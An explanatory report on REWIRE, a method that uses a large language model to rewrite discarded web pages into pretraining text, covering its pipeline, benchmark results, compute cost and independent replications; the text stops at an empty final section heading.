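# REWIRE: rewriting discarded web text to train language models

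## The shortage of web text and how REWIRE rewrites discarded pages

REWIRE (REcycling the Web with guIded REwrite) is a method for turning low-quality web pages into text fit for training large language models. Thao Nguyen and colleagues at FAIR (Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory), the University of Washington and Stanford published it in June 2025. An existing language model rewrites web pages, most of which a quality filter would have discarded, and the researchers add the best rewrites to the training text for new models. In their own tests, this raised average scores on 22 tasks by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on model size.

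REWIRE produces text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining requires a great deal of text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, mainly Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected petabytes of pages.

### From a crawl to a training set

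Much of a raw web crawl is spam, pornography, menus and boilerplate copied from site to site, and models trained on unfiltered crawls perform badly. Developers usually pass the crawl through a series of filters before training. REWIRE depends on the series described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023).

They first check only the address of each page, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words to remove fraudulent and adult sites. Software then extracts the main text of each remaining page, and a language detector drops whatever is not English, which leaves 48% of the documents. The next filters remove documents that repeat lines or phrases too often, have an abnormal length, or contain too many symbols for their number of words. They also remove stray lines, such as a count of "likes" or the label of a navigation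 button, and drop the whole document if such lines make up more than 5% of it. That leaves 23%. Deduplication removes near-copies of whole documents and then identical passages, which halves the data again and brings the total removed to nearly 90% of the crawl.

None of these rules tests whether a page is worth reading. Penedo and colleagues deliberately avoided trained classifiers, except to detect languages, because they feared that classifiers would introduce biases into the data. Later projects, including DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a 2024 testbed for comparing training sets, added a quality classifier. The DCLM team reproduced the RefinedWeb rules and removed duplicates to get DCLM-RefinedWeb, a pool of text that had not yet been through a quality classifier. They then scored every document with a fastText classifier, a small and fast program for sorting text, and kept the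 top 10% as DCLM-Baseline, the training set Nguyen and colleagues measured REWIRE against.

DCLM began with 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, and DCLM-Baseline keeps only 3.8 trillion of them, less than 2%. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Nemotron-CC* that stricter deduplication would reduce those 3.8 trillion to about 1 trillion. A developer who wanted 15 trillion tokens from this source would have to train the model on the same text many times, and repetition helps less and less after about four epochs (full passes over the training set).

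Discarding so much text matters because human-written text may be running short. The data wall is the point at which the supply of usable human text, rather than computing power, limits pretraining. Beyond it, developers can use extra computing power only to train on the same text again, with diminishing benefit. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) projects that models will have used up the public stock between 2026 and 2032 if current trends continue. The nine tenths of text that the last filter rejects are an obvious place to look for more.

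### Rephrasing before REWIRE

Lowering the quality bar would bring back the discarded text along with its faults. REWIRE builds on two earlier methods that use a language model to repair or rework the text. One is WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), which Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). In WRAP, a fairly small model, Mistral-7B, paraphrases web pages in four set styles: simple enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, terse and abstruse, or as questions and answers. It paraphrases at most 300 tokens at a time because longer passages often lost information. Maini and colleagues then mixed paraphrases and raw text one to one, so that the data for training new models would still include the typing errors and untidy prose of the real web.

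WRAP was a reaction to the practice of asking a powerful model to write textbooks or stories from scratch. That requires a model with wide knowledge, which is expensive to run, and the choice of topics can skew the result. A paraphrasing model needs much less knowledge, because the facts come from the page and the model supplies only the wording, so a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) is enough.

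Su and colleagues at NVIDIA rewrote pages differently depending on their quality. To build their dataset, Nemotron-CC, they combined three classifiers and sorted Common Crawl text into five grades. They rewrote the lowest-grade pages with WRAP's Wikipedia-style prompt to remove errors and noise. To get more text and denser text from the best pages, they used four other prompts, which produced question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions, extracts of the knowledge in a page and lists of its key facts. A 12-billion-parameter model wrote more than 1.8 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of them from low-grade pages. Su and colleagues left the grades in between, which held about 78% of the tokens, unchanged because they lacked time and computing resources.

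Both methods keep the rewriter close to its source. Su and colleagues instructed their model to preserve facts and details such as numbers. REWIRE treats the page as a first draft, which the rewriter may correct and expand, filling in gaps. The new version should stay on topic, but it can contain information that the page lacked. Nguyen and colleagues therefore chose a rewriter ten times the size of WRAP's, even though it uses more compute per token, because the quality of a thin page's rewrite depends on the model's own knowledge.

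### The pipeline

REWIRE starts from DCLM-RefinedWeb, so a "discarded" page is one that passed the rules and deduplication but fell short of the classifier's top 10%. Pages that the rules removed are not in the pool, so REWIRE never recycles them. Nguyen's *Dataset Card for Recycling-The-Web Synthetic Data* describes the starting documents as moderate in quality, and the main target as pages that are somewhat informative but not good enough for existing filters.

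The researchers rewrote every document in the pool, including those already in DCLM-Baseline, and then used a second filter to select which rewrites to keep. About 82% of the rewrites that passed came from discarded pages. The remaining 18% or so are second versions of pages whose raw text was already in the training set.

The rewriter is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. Its prompt describes the web document as a draft by an AI assistant that was trying to accomplish a task or solve a problem. The rewriter must first work out what the task was. It then takes the role of the expert best suited to that task and writes out a plan. For this stage, the prompt includes sample questions about what the core problem is, what assumptions lie beneath it, how to divide it into smaller parts, and what else one could try if the present solution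 were entirely wrong. The rewriter has to come up with its own questions to suit the document.

The rewriter produces the improved version only after this planning. It is instructed to use helpful information from the draft, improve the formatting, reason more coherently and in more depth, and leave out noise and digressions. The result must be at least as long as the draft. The researchers also tell the rewriter not to sound like the same expert every time, presumably so that the many rewrites don't all sound alike. Markers separate the planning from the finished text, which makes the planning easy to remove.

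These instructions don't forbid adding material, and the rule about length encourages it. When a short page is mostly noise, the rewriter has to add text to make a clean version at least as long as the original. Rewrites of very long pages can't meet this rule, because the researchers capped each output at 8,192 tokens, including planning. In a sample of 100,000 filtered rewrites, the longest had 6,688 tokens, while the longest document in a sample of the same size from the filtered raw text had about 178,000. The median rewrite is 695 tokens, far below the cap.

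Most rewrites never reach a training set. To choose among them, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new fastText classifier on 400,000 documents. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of synthetic instructions and answers for training AI assistants, and from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain difficult things in plain words. DCLM's own classifier was trained on the same kinds of positive examples, but REWIRE used random rewrites as the negative examples. The rewrites all come from one model and share its polish, so a classifier trained to tell good text from raw web pages would probably accept nearly all of them. Using rewrites as negative examples forces the classifier to rely on differences among the rewrites themselves.

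The pipeline keeps the top 10% of texts by this score. Texts score higher if they resemble clear explanations and assistant-like answers, whether or not they are true. No step of the pipeline verifies facts, and the researchers list fact-checking as future work.

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues mix the surviving rewrites with DCLM-Baseline in roughly equal parts. In one of their larger experiments, a pool of 345 billion tokens gave 34.5 billion tokens of filtered raw text, and rewriting the same pool gave another 34.5 billion, doubling the training set without more crawled text. They meant the rewrites to complement raw text, not replace it, partly because of the risk of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models.

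### Two pages before and after

Rewrites vary greatly in how much they keep from the original page. The researchers estimated this by converting both versions of a document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring how similar the lists were. The rewriter had mostly paraphrased the pages with high similarity. It had changed or invented much more when similarity was low, and those originals were often very short or a jumble of unrelated items such as product listings.

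The low-similarity example is a page of machine-made gibberish that looks grammatical ("Tracey non-ferrous mutilates his silence very slim"). Software has inserted search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote" and "insert pdf into powerpoint for mac", apparently to attract people searching for them. The page still made it into the pool because it has sentences, punctuation, headings and words of ordinary length, and the rules check for little more than that.

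The rewriter turned this page into a guide to putting an Excel spreadsheet into OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. The guide gives numbered steps for three methods: copying and pasting, using the "Insert" tab and attaching a file. According to the guide, pasting produces a static image and the "Insert" tab produces a live spreadsheet. A closing paragraph briefly covers images in PDFs and hyperlinks in Excel, which also appear among the search phrases. The page supplied only the topics, so every step can only have come from what Llama learned in its own training, and the page can't be used to check whether the steps are right. This is closer to distillation than to recycling. In distillation, a new model acquires a stronger model's knowledge by training on its output.

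The high-similarity example is an article on bloodless surgery, which avoids blood transfusions. The English reads as if a program had swapped words for near-synonyms. For example, blood is "missing" instead of lost, a transfusion is a "blood transplant", and the local healthcare system is a "neighborhood healthcare method". Serbian advertising phrases for heart examinations in Belgrade interrupt several sentences. But the page still had usable content to rescue, because the article's argument is intact. It argues that limiting blood loss reduces the need for transfusions and saves money, that emergency operations are mostly unsuitable for bloodless surgery, and that readers should ask their healthcare provider for details.

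The rewriter kept all of these points in their original order, restored the normal vocabulary, and dropped the Serbian phrases and a leftover "Leave a Reply". Its version is about twice as long. Much of the extra length is padding, including a final paragraph that repeats the case for bloodless surgery, but the rewriter also added the medical claim, absent from the original, that avoiding transfusions lowers the risk of complications from them. Even a rewrite that counts as a close paraphrase can therefore contain information that came from the rewriter.

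### The release

The paper appeared at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). The researchers also released 44.4 billion tokens of rewrites, all from the top 10% by classifier score. The CC-BY-NC 4.0 licence excludes commercial use. Llama 3.3's terms also apply because it generated the text. Nguyen notes that, as a result, anyone who trains a model on the data and distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama".

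The release does not include the rejected rewrites. *RePro* (2025), which presents a rival recycling method, compares that method with REWIRE using a random sample of 7.2 billion tokens from the published rewrites. It explains that REWIRE's code was not available at the time, so the procedure could not be run on *RePro*'s own pool of web pages.

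## What the authors' own experiments found

### The design of the comparison

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested REWIRE by training models from scratch on different sets of text and comparing their scores. The models have about 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 7B). Models of the same size share an architecture and training settings, and in the main experiments they also train on the same number of tokens, so only the text differs.

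The experiments simulate a shortage of good text, where a developer has to train on the same documents several times. For the 1B model, the researchers drew 72 billion tokens at random from DCLM-RefinedWeb and kept the top 10% by the DCLM classifier's score, or 7.2 billion tokens. The model trains on 28.8 billion tokens, so training on raw text alone uses each document four times. Adding 7.2 billion tokens of rewrites doubles the training set to 14.4 billion, so each document is used only twice. The proportions are similar for the 3B model (a pool of 140 billion tokens, 55.9 billion for training) and the 7B model (345 billion and 138 billion).

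Adding rewrites therefore gives the model new text and also makes it repeat the old text less often. The reduced repetition might help regardless of what the new text is like. To separate these effects, the researchers ran two controls that halved the repetition using only raw text. In one, they loosened the filter to keep the top 20% of the same pool. In the other, they doubled the pool, to 144 billion tokens for the 1B model, and still kept the top 10%. A developer who has run out of new web text could not double the pool, so the second control shows how much more crawled text would help if it were available.

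The main score is CORE, the average over the 22 tasks of the DCLM benchmark, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A "point" is 0.01 of CORE, which on a question with four options equals 0.75 percentage points of plain accuracy. The researchers also report plain accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

### Raw text with and without rewrites

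| Model | Raw text (top 10%) | Raw text plus rewrites | Raw text from a doubled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.294 |
| 3B | 0.362 | 0.375 (60/40 mix) | 0.369 |
| 7B | 0.420 | 0.445 | 0.425 |

The mixture had the highest CORE score at every size. It beat raw text from the same pool by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points, and raw text from the doubled pool by 0.5, 0.6 and 2.0. Loosening the filter from the top 10% of the web text to the top 20% did not help. The top 20% scored 0.282 at 1B, which was lower than the top 10%, and 0.363 at 3B, which was practically the same. Evidently, the second-best tenth of the web text is not worth adding without rewriting it, even when adding it halves the repetition.

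The doubled pool is the more informative control. It has twice as much raw text of the same quality, so the model trains on it for two epochs instead of four. This raises CORE by only 0.5 to 0.7 points, so reducing repetition matters little by itself. At 7B, the rewrites raised CORE five times as much as the extra raw text did, so most of their benefit must come from their content or form.

The MMLU results support the same conclusion. At 7B, accuracy rose from 0.326 with raw text to 0.447 with the mixture, while the doubled pool reached only 0.356. This is by far the largest gain from adding rewrites in any of the experiments, and the researchers did not design the rewrites for MMLU. The gain would be consistent with distillation from the 70-billion-parameter rewriter.

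Nguyen and colleagues also trained some models for longer, which meant repeating the data more. They trained the 7B model on 276 billion tokens from the same pool, enough to see the raw text eight times or the mixture four times. Adding rewrites raised CORE from 0.456 to 0.479 and MMLU from 0.426 to 0.499. The doubled pool did much better than before, scoring 0.474 on CORE and 0.472 on MMLU. Apparently, eight epochs are enough for repetition to hurt, and fresh raw text then helps CORE nearly as much as rewrites do. A longer run of the 1B model, with about ten epochs on raw text alone, gave 0.345 for raw text, 0.356 for the doubled pool and 0.369 for the mixture.

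The benefit does not depend on the DCLM classifier. The researchers repeated the test with PreSelect, a dataset that Shum and colleagues selected from DCLM-RefinedWeb using a classifier trained to find documents that predict a model's abilities. Adding rewrites to PreSelect raised CORE from 0.277 to 0.284 for the 1B model and from 0.353 to 0.367 for the 3B model.

### How firm the gains are

REWIRE's 1.3-point gain over raw text at 3B depended on the ratio of raw text to rewrites. In the 1B and 7B experiments, the researchers mixed the two in equal parts. An equal mix at 3B scored 0.364, only 0.2 points above raw text and below the doubled pool. A second 3B run, with 60% of the training tokens from raw text and 40% from rewrites, scored 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues say the ratio matters more at this size but don't explain why, and they report no 60/40 run of REWIRE at 1B or 7B.

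This weakens their claim that the gain grows with scale. With equal mixes throughout, the gains are 1.0, 0.2 and 2.5 points, which do not rise steadily with scale. The longer 1B run gained 2.4 points, about as much as the 7B model, so the amount of training and repetition may matter as much as model size.

At the smallest model size, 1B, raw text scored 0.266 on MMLU and the mixture 0.268. Both are close to guessing, and the paper prints such scores in grey. At 3B, raw text was still at chance (0.251), while the equal mix reached 0.285. The 60/40 mix, which did best on CORE, scored lower than the equal mix on MMLU, at 0.274.

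The tables also give only one score for each training set and don't report how much scores vary between repeated runs. Two models trained on identical text will differ somewhat, because the starting values and the order of the documents are random. The authors rely on the DCLM team's finding that CORE is a steady measure even for small models. On a different set of tasks, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that average scores across three training runs on the same data had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.03 to 0.33 at 3.3 billion. If CORE varies about as much, two 1B models trained on the same data could sometimes differ by a full point.

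By that standard, the 1.0-point gain at 1B could be partly luck, and an independent run in *RePro* put it at about half a point. The equal mix's 0.2-point gain at 3B is too small to distinguish from noise, but the 2.5-point gain at 7B is much too large to be noise of this size. It is also reassuring that the mixture beat its own raw text in all eight of the paper's comparisons, counting the longer runs, PreSelect and both ratios at 3B.

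### Rewrites alone, and other synthetic text

Rewrites alone are a poor substitute for raw text. A 1B model trained only on the top 10% of rewrites scored 0.270 on CORE, 1.9 points below the model trained on raw text. At 3B the gap widened to 4.5 points (0.317 against 0.362). The researchers did not report this comparison at 7B. On MMLU, however, the 3B model trained only on rewrites scored 0.286, as high as the model trained on the equal mix. The rewrites seem to be good for academic questions but to lack something in raw text that the other tasks need.

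Nguyen and colleagues compared guided rewriting with three other kinds of synthetic text, all from Su and colleagues' Nemotron-CC dataset: good pages followed by questions and answers about them, knowledge restated from good pages, and medium-quality pages rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia-style text is the closest to REWIRE, because it also draws on pages that would otherwise be left out of the training set. Nguyen and colleagues added the restated knowledge and the Wikipedia-style text to the same raw text that they used for REWIRE. They used the question-and-answer data by itself because it already contained raw pages.

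| Training text | CORE, 1B | MMLU, 1B | CORE, 3B | MMLU, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text alone | 0.289 | 0.266 | 0.362 | 0.251 |
| Raw text + REWIRE (equal mix) | 0.299 | 0.268 | 0.364 | 0.285 |
| Pages with questions and answers | 0.284 | 0.299 | 0.363 | 0.380 |
| Raw text + restated knowledge | 0.295 | 0.250 | 0.364 | 0.247 |
| Raw text + Wikipedia style | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.360 | 0.258 |

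At 1B, REWIRE has the highest CORE score, but restated knowledge is only 0.4 points behind, which is well within the noise. At 3B, the equal mixes are nearly tied. REWIRE pulls ahead with a 60/40 mix, scoring 0.375. The researchers also tried that ratio for the two rivals that needed mixing. The Wikipedia-style text rose to 0.368, and the restated knowledge stayed at 0.364.

The question-and-answer data leads to higher MMLU scores, by 3 points at 1B and nearly 10 at 3B. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to format, since MMLU is multiple-choice and so are some of the synthetic questions. That is plausible, but it makes the 7B result for REWIRE harder to interpret, because a large jump on MMLU can come from learning how to answer such questions as well as from learning more facts. The 7B experiments also include no Nemotron-CC data for comparison.

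The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the guided prompt. REWIRE's rewriter has 70 billion parameters, while NVIDIA's had 12 billion. The source pages differ too, because Su and colleagues graded pages with their own classifiers. At the 1B scale, the restated knowledge came to 2.7 billion tokens, against 7.2 billion for REWIRE, because the researchers allowed one restatement for each raw document. They meant this limit to reflect the scarcity of good pages, but it leaves the model with less new text. A fairer test of the prompt would be to give Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the same pages with a plain instruction to paraphrase them.

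### The 82% that came from discarded pages

REWIRE is mainly meant to make use of pages that a filter would throw away, and about 82% of the selected rewrites came from such pages. But these pages make up 90% of the pool by definition, so picking rewrites at random would have given them an even larger share. The other 18.3% of the selected rewrites came from the top tenth of pages, nearly twice what chance would give. A page in the top tenth had roughly an 18% chance that its rewrite would be selected, compared with roughly 9% for a page outside it.

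To measure the same relationship across the whole range of quality, the researchers took 10,000 random documents and compared the original page's score from the DCLM classifier with the rewrite's score from their own classifier. The rank correlation was 0.179, where 0 means the two orderings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. With so many documents, the correlation is certainly not due to chance, but it is weak. They conclude that REWIRE can turn low-quality pages into high-quality text.

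A low correlation may also have an explanation less favorable to REWIRE. The rewriter polishes every page in the same way, and when a page has little content, it can supply most of it. The rewrite's score may then depend more on how well the topic suits an explanation than on anything worth saving in the page. The spam page that became a guide to OneNote is an extreme example.

"Low quality" is also a broad label, covering every page below the top tenth, so both near misses and machine-made gibberish count as recycled. The 82% figure does not separate selected rewrites of near misses from those of pages at the bottom of the pool. The experiments did not train separate models on these two groups, or on rewrites of rejected pages and rewrites of good ones. They therefore show that the mixture as a whole helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the recycled pages.

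### Meaning, variety and truth

Nguyen and colleagues examined the rewrites as well as the models trained on them. For 1,000 documents, they measured how similar in meaning each rewrite was to the original page. The rewrites were generally much closer to their originals than unrelated pages were to each other, but not as close as Wikipedia-style rephrasings were to theirs.

The researchers measured variety by counting distinct pairs of consecutive words, which are fewer in text that repeats the same phrases. In samples with equal numbers of documents, raw text had the most pairs, REWIRE and Wikipedia-style text had about the same number, and restated knowledge and question-and-answer text had fewer. But longer documents tend to contain more pairs, and REWIRE's rewrites average 719 tokens, compared with 471 for the restated knowledge and 67 for the questions and answers. The researchers therefore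 repeated the count with equal numbers of tokens. Raw text still had the most pairs and REWIRE came second, only slightly ahead of the other synthetic texts.

The authors suggest that this greater variety contributes to REWIRE's higher scores. The evidence is thin, because the lead is small once length is equal and no experiment changed variety alone. Word pairs also measure wording, and text can vary in wording while covering few subjects. On a map of 1,000 documents from each source, placed by similarity of meaning, the rewrites lay apart from the filtered raw text, which the authors take as a sign that the two together cover a wider range. But the Wikipedia-style rephrasings, which add almost no content, also formed a separate cluster, so style alone could produce much of the distance.

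Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting risks "increasing hallucination in the final training set", especially because their method lets the model change what a page says. They tested the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models, but did not check the rewrites themselves for errors. When the model had to pick the one true answer, accuracy rose from 0.185 to 0.213 at 3B and from 0.234 to 0.266 at 7B. Under a second scoring method, which allows for several true answers, scores rose by 3.1 and 4.5 points.

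Average scores on a group of seven tests of world knowledge also rose, from 0.440 to 0.457 at 3B and from 0.513 to 0.543 at 7B. MMLU is one of the seven, so this evidence partly overlaps with the MMLU result. If all seven count equally, the 12-point rise on MMLU accounts for about 1.7 of the 3.0-point gain at 7B.

These results are good evidence that the added text does not make models markedly less truthful, but they can't rule out errors in the rewrites. The tests cover well-known facts and popular myths, which a 70-billion-parameter model usually gets right. An invented detail about an obscure product or a local hospital would not lower any of these scores.

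### The cost of rewriting

According to the paper, generating 100 billion tokens takes about 88,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres. The researchers generated about 400 billion tokens, which would take about 352,000 chip-hours, or two weeks on a thousand chips. The filter keeps only a tenth of that output, so the 44.4 billion tokens that Nguyen released took about 7,900 chip-hours per billion.

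A model uses roughly 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on one.

- Rewriting: 2 × 70 billion parameters × 400 billion tokens ≈ 5.6 × 10²² operations
- Training the 7B model: 6 × 7 billion parameters × 138 billion tokens ≈ 5.8 × 10²¹ operations

Making the rewrites took an estimated ten times as much computation as training the 7B model trained on them, and slightly more than all six of the paper's 7B runs combined, including the longer ones. The estimate is on the low side because it leaves out processing each page and the long prompt. Generation also tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, so the gap in chip-hours is probably wider.

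Nguyen and colleagues concede that REWIRE takes more compute than earlier methods, but they argue that a developer can generate the rewrites once and then train many models on them, for more epochs. Rewriting also takes less compute relative to training as the new model gets larger. If a developer follows the same recipe, with four epochs of raw text and a pool ten times the size of what the filter keeps, the amount of rewriting grows with the number of training tokens, but the rewriter stays the same size. Rewriting and training then take equal compute when the new model has about 58 billion parameters, and rewriting takes less than training for larger models.

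For the models in the paper, though, no baseline received the same total computation as REWIRE, which could have gone into a larger model or a longer run instead. The longer 7B experiment gives some idea of the alternative. Doubling the training on raw text alone took about a tenth of the computation that rewriting required and raised CORE from 0.420 to 0.456, above the mixture's 0.445 in the shorter run. On MMLU the mixture stayed ahead, with 0.447 against 0.426. Longer training and rewriting can also work together, and the longer mixed run reached 0.479. A developer with spare computing power but no more text would want both, while one short of computing power would do better, on these CORE scores, to train for longer first.

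## What independent experiments found

Most research groups can't afford to rewrite hundreds of billions of tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model, so other researchers have tested only parts of REWIRE. Some trained models on the rewrites that Nguyen released, and others used REWIRE's prompt with a much smaller model. The rewrites generally helped when mixed with good raw text, but cheaper methods usually helped more.

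### A small rewriter trained to stay close to the page

*RePro*, which Zichun Yu and Chenyan Xiong presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, contains the test closest to REWIRE's original recipe. Their competing method, also called RePro, uses reinforcement learning to train a rewriter with 1 or 4 billion parameters. The rewriter produces eight versions of a page, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely.

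The score combines four rewards. The quality reward is the rise in grade from the page to its rewrite, as graded from 1 to 5 by a small language model called DataMan. It counts three times as much as each of the three faithfulness rewards, which are for staying close to the page's meaning, keeping its format (a list should remain a list), and being at most a quarter longer than the original. The length reward is nearly the opposite of REWIRE's rule that a rewrite must be at least as long as its source. When Yu and Xiong removed the faithfulness rewards, the rewriter learned to get higher grades from DataMan with rewrites that were less faithful to the pages, and CORE for a 400M model fell from 0.217 to 0.195.

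The RePro paper's comparison with REWIRE follows the original design, with equal parts of filtered raw text and rewrites. The released REWIRE data came from a different pool of pages, so REWIRE in effect drew on more web text than RePro did. The paper also uses a slightly different version of CORE, with MMLU in place of CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Raw text | Raw text + REWIRE | Raw text + RePro (1B rewriter) |
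|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.217 |
| 1.4B | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.297 |
| 2.8B | 0.354 | 0.356 | 0.367 |

In Yu and Xiong's experiments, REWIRE beat raw text at every model size, but its gain shrank from 1.1 points to 0.5 and then 0.2 as the models grew. In the original paper's main results, the gain grows with model size. The mixing ratio explains much of the difference at 3B, because Yu and Xiong used equal parts throughout, and the original paper's equal mix at 3B also gained only 0.2 points. Yu and Xiong did not train a 7B model, the size at which REWIRE did best in the original paper.

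The researchers measured noise at 400M parameters by training models on three different samples of raw text. The CORE scores differed by only 0.05 points, so REWIRE's 1.1-point gain at that size is very unlikely to be luck. They did not repeat this test for the larger models, so the 0.2-point gain at 2.8B remains doubtful.

RePro gained more than twice as much as REWIRE at every size. But REWIRE beat RePro's 1B rewriter on world knowledge, by 1.4 points at 1.4B and 0.5 points at 2.8B. Yu and Xiong attribute this lead to distillation from REWIRE's larger rewriter.

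They also compared the two methods on the same pool of source pages, giving REWIRE's prompt to Qwen3-4B, the model from which they had trained RePro's 4B rewriter. At 400M, REWIRE's prompt had a CORE score of 0.199 and RePro 0.217, so neither the pages nor the underlying model explains RePro's lead. REWIRE scored almost the same with its original 70B rewriter (0.201). Nguyen and colleagues had chosen a large rewriter for its knowledge, but in this small test the extra knowledge made almost no difference to CORE.

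Yu and Xiong also tested whether the computation used for rewriting would be better used for extra training. They trained a 1.4B model on raw text alone for 115.2 billion tokens, four times as long as the model trained with RePro's rewrites. It scored 0.279, while the model with rewrites scored 0.297. But this run used the top 40% of the raw text pool, and the model did worse than one trained on the top 10% for a quarter as long (0.286). In REWIRE's experiments, a 1B model reached 0.345 after about ten passes over well-filtered raw text. A longer run on the top 10% would have been a harder test for RePro. The result also doesn't carry over to REWIRE, which uses far more computation for rewriting.

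### Prompts, formats and the size of the rewriter

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many prompts and rewriters using the same test. They trained a 1.2B-parameter model on 21 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100. The released REWIRE data scored 13.49, and DCLM's raw text scored 13.77. That difference is within the variation they found between repeated runs.

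The researchers do not say whether they mixed the released rewrites with raw text, but they probably trained on the rewrites alone. The REWIRE model scored 14.9 on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, while every model trained on a mixture containing their preferred raw text scored at least 17.5. If the REWIRE model was trained only on rewrites, then rewrites alone came closer to good raw text here than in the original experiments.

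REWIRE's released data overlaps with the benchmarks more than any other dataset tested. About 1,900 documents per billion tokens share a ten-word sequence with a test item, compared with 365 for DCLM. For REWIRE, that is about one document in 700, based on the average length of a rewrite. Most of the matches are with HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. REWIRE scored below DCLM on both, so the overlap probably did little to raise its average score.

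Niklaus and colleagues then tested REWIRE's prompt separately, using Google's Gemma 3 models as rewriters. They rewrote pages from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages that a classifier rates highly for educational value, and mixed the rewrites in equal parts with raw text from the same set. Their test differed from REWIRE in that they started with good pages and did not select the best tenth of the rewrites.

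| Rewriter for REWIRE's prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 13.29 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14.24 |

The raw half of the mixture was FineWeb-HQ, which scores 11.82 by itself. Mixing in guided rewrites raised that score by 1.9 points with the 1B rewriter and 2.8 with the 4B one. The 1B result is about the same as DCLM's 13.77.

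With this prompt, a 4B rewriter did better than a 1B one, perhaps because the prompt's many steps are hard for a very small model to follow. Rewriters larger than 4B did no better. With a simpler prompt that asks for a maths problem, the 1B rewriter did best (15.31, against 14.76 for the 27B one).

Niklaus and colleagues compared 1B and 12B rewriters on low-quality pages, using four prompts other than guided rewriting. The 12B rewriter did better with only one prompt. They did not test guided rewriting on pages with little content, where a large rewriter's knowledge should matter most.

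Changing the format of the rewritten text helped more than using a larger rewriter. With Gemma 3 1B as the rewriter, maths problems with worked solutions scored 15.31, tables followed by a question scored 14.83, lists of frequently asked questions scored 14.45, and tutorials scored 14.30.

Part of this advantage may come from the rewritten text resembling the benchmarks. The maths format beat DCLM by 1.5 points, and about 0.9 of that came from one test, SQuAD v2, in which a model answers questions about a passage. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, the score rose only from 10.9 to 12.4. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA fell.

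The quality of the maths also seems to matter little. When Niklaus and colleagues gave the same prompt to SmolLM2, a 1.7B model, 23% of its "maths problems" contained no digits, and only 57% of its equations were correct. Qwen3 got 79% right, yet models trained on SmolLM2's output did better. The researchers attribute this to the variety of SmolLM2's output, since Qwen3 opened three quarters of its texts in the same way. They also caution that text that matches a benchmark's format isn't necessarily good training text in general. The ranking of formats is therefore weak evidence against REWIRE's plain prose for purposes other than answering questions.

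### Rewrites without a filter or raw text

*DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with several others, including REWIRE. In the *DataOrchestra* method, a small model decides whether to delete each passage, leave it alone or clean it, and writes specific instructions for any rewriting. The REWIRE test differed greatly from the original recipe. Qwen3-4B rewrote text from RedPajama-V2, another collection drawn from Common Crawl, and the researchers trained on the result without filtering it or adding raw text.

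Even so, the rewrites scored slightly above unfiltered raw text on an average of 11 benchmarks. At 7B the scores were 45.00 and 44.79. The small difference hides large ones in opposite directions:

| Test, 7B model | Raw text | REWIRE's approach |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 27.8 | 32.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 52.6 | 46.3 |
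| PIQA (practical common sense) | 72.3 | 69.3 |

The original experiments with rewrites alone had similar results. The split also shows how much a verdict on REWIRE depends on which tests are averaged. Filtering the raw text with simple rules, without rewriting, scored higher overall (45.41). On REWIRE's own starting pool, DCLM-RefinedWeb, a 0.5B model trained on the unfiltered rewrites scored 38.37, compared with 38.88 for raw text.

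RePro scored 43.27 in the 7B test, lower than REWIRE. The order was reversed in Yu and Xiong's own 400M experiment, which filtered the rewrites. There, training on RePro's rewrites alone scored 0.202, compared with 0.190 for filtered raw text and 0.187 for REWIRE's rewrites alone. A likely reason for the reversal is that RePro rewrites pages faithfully, so a page with no useful content still has none afterwards and needs to be filtered out. REWIRE's rewriter adds new material to such pages.

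Huang and colleagues also tried mixing with a 0.5B model, using 10 billion tokens each of rewrites and raw text. When they used DCLM's classifier to choose the best of both, the score for REWIRE's approach rose from 38.26 to more than 39.09, the score of ProX, which filters raw text and cuts noisy lines without rewriting. Unfiltered raw text scored 37.63. When they chose at random, REWIRE's approach scored close to raw text or below it. These results support REWIRE's practice of filtering and mixing, but the comparison included no model trained only on raw text chosen by the same classifier, so some of the gain may come from better raw text rather than from the rewrites.

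### What rewriting loses and adds

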